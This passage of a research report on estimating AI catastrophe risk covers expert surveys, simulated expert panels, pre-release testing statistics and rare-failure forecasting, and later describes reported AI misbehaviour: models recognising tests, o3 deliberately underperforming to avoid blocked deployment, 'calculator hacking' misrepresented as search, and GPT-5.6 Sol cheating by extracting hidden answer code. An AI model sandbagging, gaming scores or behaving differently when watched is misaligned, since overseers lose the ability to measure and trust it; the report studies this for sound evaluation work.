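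The choice of experts can change the answer considerably. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked two panels how likely attackers would be to create working malware with AI systems of various abilities. The baseline without AI was 25 per cent. Lorenz and Fritz calculate that the panels' answers differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. Such disagreement may arise partly because experts understand the questions differently. A developer of these risk models reports in *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, that this often happens even with very narrow questions.

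Consulting experts is also slow. A Delphi study with three rounds typically takes three or four months. A risk assessment of five American nuclear plants, published in 1990, took years and needed several hundred experts. Reactors change little in that time, but an AI company may release several new systems.

### What 272 experts told the MIT study

Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method for a much broader question. In three rounds between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries considered 24 categories of AI risk. They rated only the categories they said they knew about, so between 34 and 163 experts rated each one. For each category, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm in the period up to 2030, from negligible to catastrophic (more than a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable damage).

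The experts did this twice, first assuming that companies and governments would carry on as they were, and then that they would take practical, cost-effective precautions. Under the first assumption, the average probability of catastrophe was above 10 per cent for 18 of the 24 categories. With precautions, it stayed above 10 per cent for five: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and concentration of power. It was at least 5 per cent for all 24.

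| Category | Catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | With practical precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

These probabilities can't be added up, because 18 risks of 10 per cent each would come to 180 per cent. The chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9^18, or about 85 per cent, if the 18 risks were independent, and 10 per cent if they all described the same disaster. The true figure should lie between these two, because the categories overlap and one problem can cause another. For example, a race between developers could make both misuse and misalignment more likely. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask the experts for a combined probability.

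Neil Thompson, a co-author of the study, says in a press release on GlobeNewswire (2026) that risks at this level would be considered intolerable in nuclear power or aviation. Ten per cent over five years is about 2 per cent a year, compared with the British nuclear limit of 1 in 10,000. However, nuclear figures are based on the failure rates of parts, while the MIT figures are averages of what people believe. The comparison is a good argument for taking the experts' concern seriously, but it doesn't show that anyone has measured a risk of 2 per cent a year.

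The experts may also be more worried than their colleagues. Some nominated themselves, and of the 826 people whose invitations Saeri and colleagues could track, only 163 completed the survey. Letting people rate only their own specialities may have raised the figures further, since someone who thinks a danger is negligible is less likely to spend a career on it. The confidence interval for dangerous capabilities, from 16.9 to 26.4 per cent, describes how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, so it doesn't account for any such bias.

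The drop from 21.5 to 12 per cent doesn't measure the effect of any particular safeguard either. Saeri and colleagues described the precautions in one sentence, so one expert might have imagined better filters and another an international treaty. The study is stronger evidence that concern among specialists is broad and that they consider some risks more serious than others.

### How good are forecasters' track records?

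We might trust experts' estimates more if their earlier predictions about AI had come true. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly questions a panel of prominent computer scientists, economists, policy experts and technical staff at AI companies, along with superforecasters. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) defines superforecasters partly as people who ranked in the top 2 per cent for accuracy in a tournament run by IARPA, an American intelligence research agency. Superforecasters have succeeded mostly on near-term political and economic questions, and there is much less evidence that they predict technology or the distant future as well.

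In 2026, the institute reported that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating AI progress. We can't tell from this whether experts' estimates of the probability of catastrophe are too low. An expert who underestimates AI progress may also overestimate how easily a capable AI system leads to disaster, and these errors shift the estimate in opposite directions.

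Forecasters can estimate what would happen if AI reached a certain level of ability separately from when it will get there. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. An expert who is wrong about when AI will pass the test could still be right about the danger once it does. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* similarly asks about large catastrophes under different assumptions about AI progress.

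It takes a long time to build a track record on rare events. Suppose one forecaster gives a catastrophe a 1 per cent chance over five years and another gives it 10 per cent. If no catastrophe happens, the first gave that outcome a 99 per cent chance and the second gave it 90 per cent. The result is very weak evidence for the first forecaster over the second, with a likelihood ratio of 1.1 to 1.

More questions help only if they are independent. If the two forecasters gave these probabilities for each of 18 independent catastrophes and none occurred, the evidence would favour the forecaster with the lower probabilities by about 5.6 to 1. If all 18 depended on the same underlying event, the ratio would still be 1.1 to 1. So even if no catastrophe occurred by 2030, that would not clearly show that the experts in the MIT study were too pessimistic.

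### AI systems in the role of experts

Murray and colleagues needed thousands of estimates for their nine scenarios, far more than nine people had time to supply. So they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 five invented personas with different backgrounds in cybersecurity and asked each for estimates. In the ransomware scenario, where they also had human estimates, the personas' probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human ones on average and never more than 15 per cent away. The personas' estimates of quantities such as the number of gangs were up to 70 per cent lower than the human ones.

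The simulated experts also sometimes predicted that attackers would gain less from a more capable AI system than from a weaker one. This contradicted the instructions, under which the more capable system could do everything the weaker one could.

Lorenz and Fritz tested simulated experts on questions with known answers. They took the published scores of AI agents on three hacking benchmarks, hid one score at a time, and asked a panel of five simulated experts to estimate it from the rest. With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the average error was between 4.5 and 6.1 percentage points, depending on the benchmark. Guessing the average of the other scores gave errors of 12 to 20 points. The estimates became little better than noise when Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, so the panels had been using what they knew about the agents.

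This is impressive, but predicting a test score from other test scores is easier than predicting what criminals will do. The panels also judged their own uncertainty poorly. The ranges they called plausible contained the true score in only 39 to 80 per cent of cases.

On the malware question, GPT-5.1's estimates differed from one human panel's by an average of 5 points, while the two human panels differed from each other by 16.6 points. But AI and human estimates may be similar because both draw on the same reports, in which case both would repeat any mistakes in those reports. Lorenz and Fritz used AI panels to repeat a study of how much melting ice sheets will raise the sea level. For 2050, under high warming, the AI panels' median was about half the human experts' 120 millimetres.

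Researchers can quickly question an AI panel again. In the ransomware study, the simulated experts read in their briefing that 30 per cent of victims pay and that paying victims hand over $550,000 on average. Most of them multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000, although the question was about the amount a paying victim hands over. Lorenz and Fritz found the misunderstanding in the written reasoning, reworded the question and ran it again. GPT-5.1's answers were then within 6 per cent of the human median. A human panel can misread a question too, but getting everyone to answer it again might take weeks.

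Agreement among five simulated experts is only slightly more convincing than the estimate of one. In the same study, first estimates differed by 2.4 points between personas on one AI system, and by 4.8 points between AI systems given the same persona. After the panel had seen a summary of its answers, the gap between personas shrank to 0.5 points.

Using AI to judge the dangers of AI is also circular. In the cyber study, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on one benchmark helped define the "state of the art" level, and the same AI system then estimated how much attackers would gain at that level. If it misjudged what such systems can do, its estimate would reflect that mistake. Jackson and colleagues worry that more capable systems might recognise such an exercise and skew their answers. Nothing in these studies suggests that this happened, but it would be hard to detect because nobody knows the right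 answers.

Using AI systems from several companies would reduce the effect of any one system's biases, though the systems may have been trained on much of the same text. Murray and colleagues had a human expert review all the simulated estimates of uplift. A reviewer can spot an absurd estimate, but would find it much harder to notice that hundreds of plausible ones are all somewhat too low.

### Checking a risk model before the catastrophe

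Jackson and colleagues discuss several partial checks for risk models of catastrophes that have never happened.

Analysts can backtest a risk model by checking its predictions against smaller harms that have already happened. If a model of ransomware predicts about 165 successful attacks a year but police recorded 1,600, something is wrong. A good match would be encouraging, but it wouldn't show that the model works for disasters a thousand times larger.

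Suppose 165 attacks a year each do at least $1 million of damage. If attacks become ten times rarer with every tenfold increase in damage, there will be about 16 a year above $10 million and one above $1 billion every six years. If they become about 30 times rarer instead, there will be about five a year above $10 million and one above $1 billion every 190 years. Records might be too patchy to distinguish 16 attacks a year from five, but the chance of a billion-dollar attack differs about thirtyfold between the two cases.

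Sensitivity analysis shows which uncertain numbers matter most. Analysts change one number at a time within its plausible range and see how much the result changes. In the invented example of the ransomware gangs, the estimated harm with AI was $165 million a year. Varying the number of gangs from 50 to 500 moves the estimate from $55 million to $551 million, while varying the chance of getting into a network from 0.6 to 0.8 moves it only from $142 million to $189 million. The analysts should therefore spend their time finding out how many gangs there are. But they can only vary numbers already in the risk model, so the analysis won't reveal a method of attack they left out.

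Sometimes analysts only need to know which factors matter most. They can repeat the calculation with different experts' estimates and see whether the factors stay in the same order. Jackson and colleagues argue that two risk models can disagree about the total and still be useful if they rank the possible defences in the same order. If one model puts the harm at $20 million and the other at $200 million, but both rank better network security as the most effective defence, a firm can decide to invest in it, but a regulator with a limit of $100 million still doesn't know whether the risk exceeds it. A stable order may also only mean that the experts share a mistaken idea.

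Experiments can test some individual steps in a risk model. Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing the model's estimates with the results of uplift trials before adding those results to it. If experts had predicted that mid-2025 AI would let 40 per cent of novices finish a laboratory sequence like the one in the trial by Hong and colleagues, the trial's result would give them reason to doubt their other estimates about novices too. But no trial can show how many groups want to cause an epidemic, and nobody can ethically test how far a dangerous virus would spread.

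Analysts can build several risk models with different assumptions and compare them, as climate scientists do. Agreement is reassuring if the models rely on different evidence, but much less so if they all use the same benchmarks and the same few experts. Disagreement can help show which assumptions matter most.

Weather forecasters combine their models by giving more weight to those that have predicted well. They can do this because they find out every day what the weather was. Analysts of AI catastrophes have no such record, so they have to choose the weights by judgement. The type of average also matters. Suppose one risk model puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 per year and another at 1 in 100,000. The ordinary average is about 1 in 2,000, which is close to the more pessimistic estimate. The geometric average is 1 in 10,000, which is ten times lower than one estimate and ten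 times higher than the other.

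## How far can tests before release predict behaviour afterwards?

Some of the numbers in a risk model describe how an AI system behaves, and a company can measure these itself instead of asking experts. For example, it might ask a system 10,000 dangerous questions before release and find that the system refuses them all. This is better evidence than an expert's opinion, but the system may still answer some dangerous questions after release.

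### What 10,000 clean tests prove

If a system fails on a share p of questions, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. If no failures are seen, the upper limit on p at 95 per cent confidence is the value that makes this chance 5 per cent, which is very close to 3/n for large n. So after 10,000 tests without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000. On a service with 100 million uses a day, that would be about 30,000 failures a day.

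It would take about three billion failure-free flight-hours to demonstrate, this way, that an aircraft meets aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need more than 340 years. Aircraft engineers therefore analyse the parts and how they combine, which is much harder to do for an AI system. By the same arithmetic, a company needs failure-free tests equal to three years of use to show that its service will average less than one failure a year. At 100 million uses a day, that is about 110 billion tests.

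The bound also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the company notices every failure. If its grader misses half the failures, the bound doubles to 6 in 10,000.

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model that refuses a harmful question once may answer it when asked again. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested five fairly small models that anyone can download on 313 harmful questions. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6 per cent of the questions when it answered each one once, always choosing the most likely next word. When it answered each question 10,000 times with random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3 to 17.9 per cent.

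Some of this increase could come from mistakes by the AI model that judged the answers. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for 63 per cent of questions, even if every answer were harmless. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes. Still, one answer per question is too few to show that a system handles the question safely.

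### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI makes its tests resemble real use by replaying past conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take conversations with an older model, remove its last answer, and have the new model write a replacement. They count how often the new answers show each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and compare these rates with the actual rates after release. Replayed conversations also give the model fewer clues that it is being tested.

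The median forecast was wrong by a factor of only 1.5, according to OpenAI's summary of the work, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting the action as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

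Overall, the simulation did about as well as simply assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor. It came closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better. It did better where behaviour had changed, coming closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, which are the categories that matter most to a company deciding whether to release a model. OpenAI describes the GPT-5.4 forecasts as pre-registered, but Williams and colleagues disclose that the forecasts include a change to the method made after the model's release. The researchers had not yet looked at the real rates used for the comparison, so this is a fairly minor weakness.

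Rare failures are a bigger problem. OpenAI says its experiments can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10 per cent chance of turning up in a test that replays a million of them, but it would happen about ten times a day on a service with 100 million daily conversations.

AI agents are harder to replay because they edit files and send requests to other computers. Letting an unreleased agent do this on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another AI model imitate the responses of the agent's tools, using the original conversation and a copy of the code. An AI judge asked to pick out the real session chose the imitation 49.5 per cent of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. This is encouraging, but the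 test covered only coding sessions by OpenAI employees for which a full copy of the code existed.

### Extrapolating from near misses

A count of failures does not show how close the system came to failing on the other questions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure this with each question's elicitation probability, which is the chance that a single answer shows the harmful behaviour. A system might refuse two questions in a test even though its chance of answering harmfully was one in ten for the first and one in a billion for the second.

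Jones and colleagues use these probabilities to forecast the most dangerous question that the system will meet after release.

1. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which is higher for more dangerous questions.

2. They take the ten highest scores and work out what share S of questions scores higher than each. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, gives some reason to expect a straight line:

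   log S(ψ) = aψ + b

3. They extend the line. The worst of n questions should score about as high as the level that only one question in n exceeds. Setting S to 1/n gives that score:

   Q(n) = −(log n + b) / a

4. They turn the score back into a probability, p = exp(−exp(−Q)).

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the formula in step 3 in this form. The original paper has the wrong sign on b.

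In an invented example, one test question in 100 has at least a 1 in 10^6 chance of a harmful answer, and one in 1,000 has at least a 1 in 10^4 chance. The exponent falls by a third, from 6 to 4, and on the fitted line it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of questions. The worst of 10,000 questions would then have about a 1 in 460 chance of a harmful answer, the worst of 100,000 about 1 in 60, and the worst of a million about 1 in 15. A company that asked 1,000 questions once each would probably have seen no harmful answers.

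Jones and colleagues tested this method on AI-written questions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 questions to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000, and were wrong by a factor of about 50 on average. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the scores instead of only the highest ten, was wrong by a factor of about 250. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so even errors this large were often small in absolute terms.

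Accuracy varied widely around the average. Seventy-two per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. If that figure and the average cover the same forecasts, the other 28 per cent must have been wrong by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. When Jones and colleagues used 900 questions to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86 per cent of forecasts were within a factor of ten.

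Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence. This takes little computation but misses answers that give the same information in other words. In a smaller check, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers and looked for a telltale keyword. They correctly predicted in 75 per cent of cases whether the worst question would produce the keyword more than half the time.

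The researchers also applied the method to propensities, which matter for loss of control. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet many instructions about its role and forecast the probability that, under the worst instruction, it would choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question. The forecasts were off by an average of 5 percentage points, or 14 in the harder cases where no instruction in the test had made the bad answer the more likely one. The researchers caution that a model's multiple-choice answers may not reflect what it does in more open-ended situations.

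The forecasts covered at most about 1,000 times as many questions as the test. A company that tests 1,000 questions and expects a billion after release would have to extrapolate a million-fold. Jones and colleagues think the forecasts could be extended that far, but they could not check because generating billions of questions would cost too much.

### Why the forecasts can be too low

Schwarzer and Niekum tried the method on real messages, marked as toxic, that users had sent to chatbots, and measured the probability that a model's reply began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one of the worse cases, a forecast from 250 messages to 2,050, only about eight times as many, was too low by a factor of about 60.

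They trace such errors to several causes. Random variation in which questions are in the test tends to make the forecast too high. If the true tail curves away from the straight line, the forecast can be too high or too low. It is likely to be too low if the test is missing a rare, dangerous kind of question. For example, if such questions make up 1 in 10,000 uses, a test with 1,000 questions has about a 90 per cent chance of containing none, while a million uses will contain about 100. If the system's behaviour on the other questions reveals nothing about the missing kind, no formula can account for it.

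Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose changing the AI system instead of the formula. They train it so that its behaviour on common questions predicts its worst behaviour on rare ones. On new sets of toxic messages, this cut the squared error of the forecasts to about a third.

Training a model to match a forecast of its own behaviour can make it less safe. In one trial, Schwarzer and Niekum trained a model without their usual precautions in a game where it had to keep a password secret. The forecasts became more accurate, but the highest chance of the model revealing the password rose from about 11 per cent to over 50 per cent. Their full method blocks changes that would raise the risk scores, and they advise checking the trained model with measurements not used in training. They have tried the method only on models with up to 8 billion parameters, so it is unclear how well it would work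 on frontier AI.

### Making rare failures common

Another approach, called importance sampling, is to make failures more common in the test and then correct for this when estimating their rate. Suppose a system fails on one input in a million. Testers who know roughly what such inputs look like might make them 10,000 times more common in the test, so that one test in 100 fails. They then count each failure as 1/10,000 of a failure. With 10,000 tests they would see about 100 failures and estimate a true rate of about one in a million, whereas 10,000 ordinary tests would probably show no failures.

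Wu and Hilton (2024), of the Alignment Research Center, compared this approach with an alternative in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They wanted to estimate how often an AI model's output has some property, even if ordinary sampling would never show it. They called this problem low probability estimation, and assumed access to the model and an exact description of its possible inputs. They ran tiny language models on about 4.3 billion random inputs to learn the true probabilities, and picked output words that came up between once in 100,000 runs and once in a billion. They then used each method to estimate these probabilities from about 65,000 runs.

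Importance sampling did best, but it only works if testers can find inputs that cause the failure. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function that scrambles its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen output, yet the output's probability is easy to estimate by treating the function as random. Testers would face a similar difficulty with an AI system that misbehaves only when its input contains a secret password.

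Their alternative uses the model's internal state. One version splits the state from each run into two parts, then combines every first part with every second part. About 65,000 runs then yield over four billion artificial ones, and the testers count how many would produce the rare word. The calculation assumes the two parts are independent, so, as with the reactor's pumps, the answer can be badly wrong if they aren't. This method performed better than ordinary sampling but not better than importance sampling.

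Wu and Hilton studied single-word outputs from models with at most four layers, using strings of randomly chosen words as inputs. Angell and colleagues have since applied importance sampling to whole answers from larger models. They alter a model's internal activity to make it less likely to refuse, sample its answers, and weight each answer by how likely the original model was to give it compared with the altered one. This let them estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers, and they generally needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than ordinary sampling would.

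The method requires access to the model's internals, which outside assessors often lack. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) covers cases where testers see only prompts and responses. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues offer a more general set of tools for studying rare outputs in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), but according to Angell and colleagues, they tried it on the readability of simple stories, not on safety failures. Schwarzer and Niekum also point out that deliberately causing many severe failures can itself be dangerous. An agent with working tools could do a lot of damage during such tests, whereas a harmful sentence produced in a laboratory does little.

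### Users who search for failures

All these methods estimate how a system behaves on a given mix of questions. People who want to misuse it will change the mix.

Small changes in wording can greatly change how likely a model is to give a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had an AI model reword each of a set of harmful questions 25 times, without trying to trick the system. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's chance of answering harmfully rose from about 1 in a million to 19 per cent with the most effective wording. The small group in the rented laboratory could find such a wording just by rephrasing its question repeatedly.

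Once a user finds a question that gets a harmful answer, others can copy it. Suppose one question in a million has an even chance of getting a harmful answer, and the rest are safe. If people ask 100 million ordinary questions a day, the system would give about 50 harmful answers a day. If someone then posted one of the dangerous questions online and 10,000 people tried it, the system would give about 5,000 more harmful answers, although it had not changed.

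Angell and colleagues report that they could predict the worst case among questions they had not tested. However, they randomly divided 7,725 rewordings of 309 questions into a test set and a larger set to predict, so most of the untested questions were probably rewordings of tested ones. This is good evidence that a sample of wordings can represent other wordings, but weak evidence about new kinds of attack.

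### New uses and shared failures

Honest users change their behaviour too. Williams and colleagues found that the shift in conversations from one GPT-5 model to the next caused less error than differences between their simulation and the real service. With a perfect simulation, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5-fold. But these models were successive versions of the same product. If a company lets a chatbot manage people's bank accounts for the first time, past conversations will contain few examples of what can go wrong. Schwarzer and Niekum show mathematically that, if a service is large enough, two sets of questions can look almost identical on average and still differ by any amount in their worst cases.

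It is also hard to tell from the average failure rate whether failures will happen together. Suppose a system fails once in 100 million uses and the service has 100 million uses a day. If the failures are independent, there will be about one a day, and the company can deal with each as it comes. If they all depend on a shared trigger, such as a faulty software update that reaches every copy at once, there might be none for ten years and then 3,650 in a day. The average rate is the same, but 3,650 failures in a day could overwhelm the people who have to respond.

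An event that affects every copy of a model on the same day, such as an update or an outage, could trigger a failure. Testing more conversations on an ordinary day wouldn't reveal such a trigger, because 10,000 conversations on one day amount to a single test of that day's conditions. A company would need to test about 3,000 varied days without a failure to show, at 95 per cent confidence, that such failures occur on fewer than one day in 1,000. It can simulate shared events, but the tests then depend on someone having thought of the right ones.

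### When the system improves after the test

A test measures an AI system together with its instructions and tools. Ziosi and colleagues note that the capabilities of frontier AI depend on prompting, connections to tools and interactions with other systems, all of which can change after release without further training.

A small improvement in an agent's reliability at each step can greatly raise its chance of finishing a long task. An agent that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time has about a 12 per cent chance of completing 20 steps. If a better tool raises the success rate per step to 97 per cent, the agent's chance of finishing rises to 54 per cent. An assessor who tested the agent only without the tool might conclude that it was too unreliable to be dangerous.

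*AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed improvements made after a system's initial training, including better prompts, access to tools, and choosing the best of several answers. It estimated that, for most of these improvements, a developer would have needed more than five times as much computing power in training to get the same gain. The exact figures are dated and come from benchmarks, but a capability test still shows only the minimum a system can do, and later improvements may let it do more.

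Testers can reduce this problem by using the best tools available and leaving a margin for tools developed later. The size of that margin is mostly guesswork. It should be larger for a model that anyone can download, because a company can retest or withdraw a system on its own servers but cannot recall copies from other people's computers.

### Forecasting a system before training it

Before a new AI system exists, nobody can sample its answers. Developers can still train a series of small models and extrapolate. They usually predict the loss, a measure of how badly a model guesses the next word in a text. As the computing power C used in training grows, the loss tends to follow a smooth curve of the form

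L = A × C^(−k) + L₀

where L₀ is the part that no amount of computing power removes. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an accurate forecast of GPT-4's loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. OpenAI also predicted the model's success rate on a set of programming problems from runs with at most a thousandth.

Specific abilities are harder to predict. The same report describes a reasoning test on which larger models had done worse than smaller ones, until GPT-4 reversed the trend. A forecaster who extended the earlier results would have expected GPT-4 to do worse. Loss is also an average over all kinds of text, so we can forecast it accurately without knowing whether the next system will be able to help someone grow a virus.

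Abilities can seem to appear suddenly partly because an agent must get many steps right to complete a long task. An agent that gets each step right half the time completes a 20-step task about once in a million attempts, while one that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time completes it about once in eight. Tests of the weaker agent would show only failures, so forecasters would have no trend to extrapolate. They can instead look at success on single steps, if they know which steps matter and whether failures on them are independent.

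Once AI systems score near the maximum on a benchmark, it can't show whether a forecast of further progress was right. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, tries to avoid a fixed ceiling by measuring a system's time horizon. This is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the system completes with a 50% success rate. But in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

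Suppose a system has a horizon of 16 hours. If horizons double every seven months, a system a year later should manage tasks of about 52 hours. If they double every four months, it should manage 128 hours, or more than three working weeks. An unsupervised agent could do much more in the second case, but METR's current tasks couldn't reliably show which forecast was right. Longer tasks would help, but testers would need to measure how long they take people. If a task takes a skilled person a month, testers may have to wait a month for one completed attempt, and by then the developer may already be training the next system.

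## What does a test show if the system can recognise it?

Unlike a valve under inspection, a language model may behave better when it recognises a test. If it does, even thousands of clean results are weak evidence about how it will behave with real users.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model misbehaves in 1 per cent of the conversations it takes to be real and never in those it takes to be tests. It recognises 90 per cent of tests and mistakes 10 per cent of real conversations for tests. It will then misbehave in 0.1 per cent of tests but in 0.9 per cent of real conversations. Running more tests of the same kind would give a more precise estimate of the 0.1 per cent rate, but would not reveal the 0.9 per cent rate.

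### Cheating cars and dishonest employees

This problem has arisen before in car testing. In 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of selling diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests. The software ran the pollution controls fully during a test and weakened them on the road, where the cars gave off up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers had noticed the difference by measuring emissions while driving the cars on ordinary roads.

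AI companies can copy this remedy by testing a model on real conversations. But regulators wanted to know what the cars did on an ordinary drive, while people who worry about loss of control want to know what a model does with a rare opportunity, such as a chance to copy itself to an outside server. Volkswagen's engineers also deliberately wrote their rule into the software, where investigators could look for it. A model can learn to recognise tests during training without anyone intending it, in which case no line of code contains the rule.

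Employers have long tested people who may be deceiving them. A bank can send an inspector unannounced or have someone pose as a customer, and this works as long as the employee doesn't suspect anything. AI testers have some advantages over the bank, since they can put the same question to identical copies of a model a thousand times, change one detail to see what difference it makes, and examine what happens inside the model. But the model may have been trained on text about the tests, which could help it recognise them.

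### How well do models recognise tests?

A model can recognise a test and still behave as usual, so it helps to measure recognition separately from its effects. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured recognition in 12 models, using 746 records of chats and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. It asked each model up to five questions about every record, such as whether someone was likely to use the answer or only to score it. Recognition was scored by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen one from real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1.

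The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older models. Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper limit, because a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to recognise one unprompted. This is reasonable if the models answer honestly, which nobody has checked.

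Researchers can also count how often a model mentions the test without being asked. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, did this with OpenAI in a September 2025 study. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, describe one stretch of training for OpenAI's o3, before it had any safety training. This stretch rewarded the model for solving difficult tasks and included no alignment tests. Over its course, the share of samples on alignment tests in which the model wrote that it was probably in such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. The share stayed at zero on capability tests, so the model hadn't simply started mentioning alignment tests everywhere.

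The model also reasoned more about how someone might grade or monitor it, which Schoen and Nitishinskaya call metagaming. Even so, in these tests it took misaligned actions about as often at the end of this training as at the beginning.

### Does recognition change behaviour?

Other experiments have found an effect. Anthropic's researchers suppressed patterns of internal activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that were connected with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests much less and misbehaved more, as Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research explains in his talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*. We would expect this if the model had been behaving better because it recognised the test. But suppressing a general sense of suspicion could also change behaviour in other ways, for example by making a model less careful about dubious instructions.

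*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) summarises several more experiments, with mixed results. In the 2025 study by Apollo and OpenAI, reasoning about being tested made models less likely to act covertly, so some of the improvement measured after training against scheming may come from better recognition of tests. Another team found that the model Kimi K2.5 refused more harmful requests when it mentioned being tested. A third team inserted such remarks into the reasoning of several models that anyone can download, and found little effect on their benchmark results.

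A model's test results can change even if it never mentions the test. Heidari and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained models on invented documents about how safety tests work. The models then got safer scores on such tests without writing that they were being tested.

Large effects may also be limited to a few models. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) describes a study that tested 25 models for a compliance gap, a difference in how readily a model complies with requests depending on whether it thinks its developers are watching. Only five had a gap of more than 1 percentage point. An average over many models is therefore of little use to an assessor judging one of them.

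It is uncertain whether recognising a test makes a model look safer or more dangerous. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) point out in *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* that a model may help with a harmful request more readily if it thinks the request is only a test and nobody will get hurt. The test would then overstate the danger, so an assessor who raised every risk estimate on the assumption that recognition always hides misbehaviour would sometimes be wrong.

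### Deliberate underperformance

Researchers say a model is sandbagging when it hides what it can do. In one test that Schoen and Nitishinskaya describe, a model learns that its developers won't deploy it if it scores above a certain level on a set of questions. The released version of o3 deliberately underperformed in 10.8 per cent of samples, up from 1.7 per cent before its later training. The researchers also tested earlier versions of o3 with the rule reversed, so that a low score would block deployment. The model's awareness of the test had grown during training only under the original rule, which gave it a reason to do badly.

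The size of the problem depends on which answers a model deliberately gets wrong. If a model that could score 60 per cent spoiled a random tenth of its correct answers, it would score 54 per cent, and few risk estimates would change much. If it spoiled only its answers about growing viruses, its overall score might hardly change, but assessors would miss the ability they were looking for and underestimate how much the model could help the small group in the rented laboratory.

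When today's models underperform on purpose, they often reveal it in their written reasoning. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined 2,419 answers from models that had been induced to underperform. In 99.3 per cent of cases, the model had reasoned openly about the test, and it answered correctly once that reasoning was replaced with reasoning that ignored the test. This is encouraging for monitoring written reasoning, but a model prompted to underperform may hide it less carefully than one with its own reasons for doing so.

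### Gaming the score

A model can also inflate its score by cheating. When METR tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it found more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same standard set-up. METR (2026) counts a model as cheating when it exploits a fault in the test or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. In one case, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

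| How METR counted cheating | Time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | beyond the range of reliable measurement |

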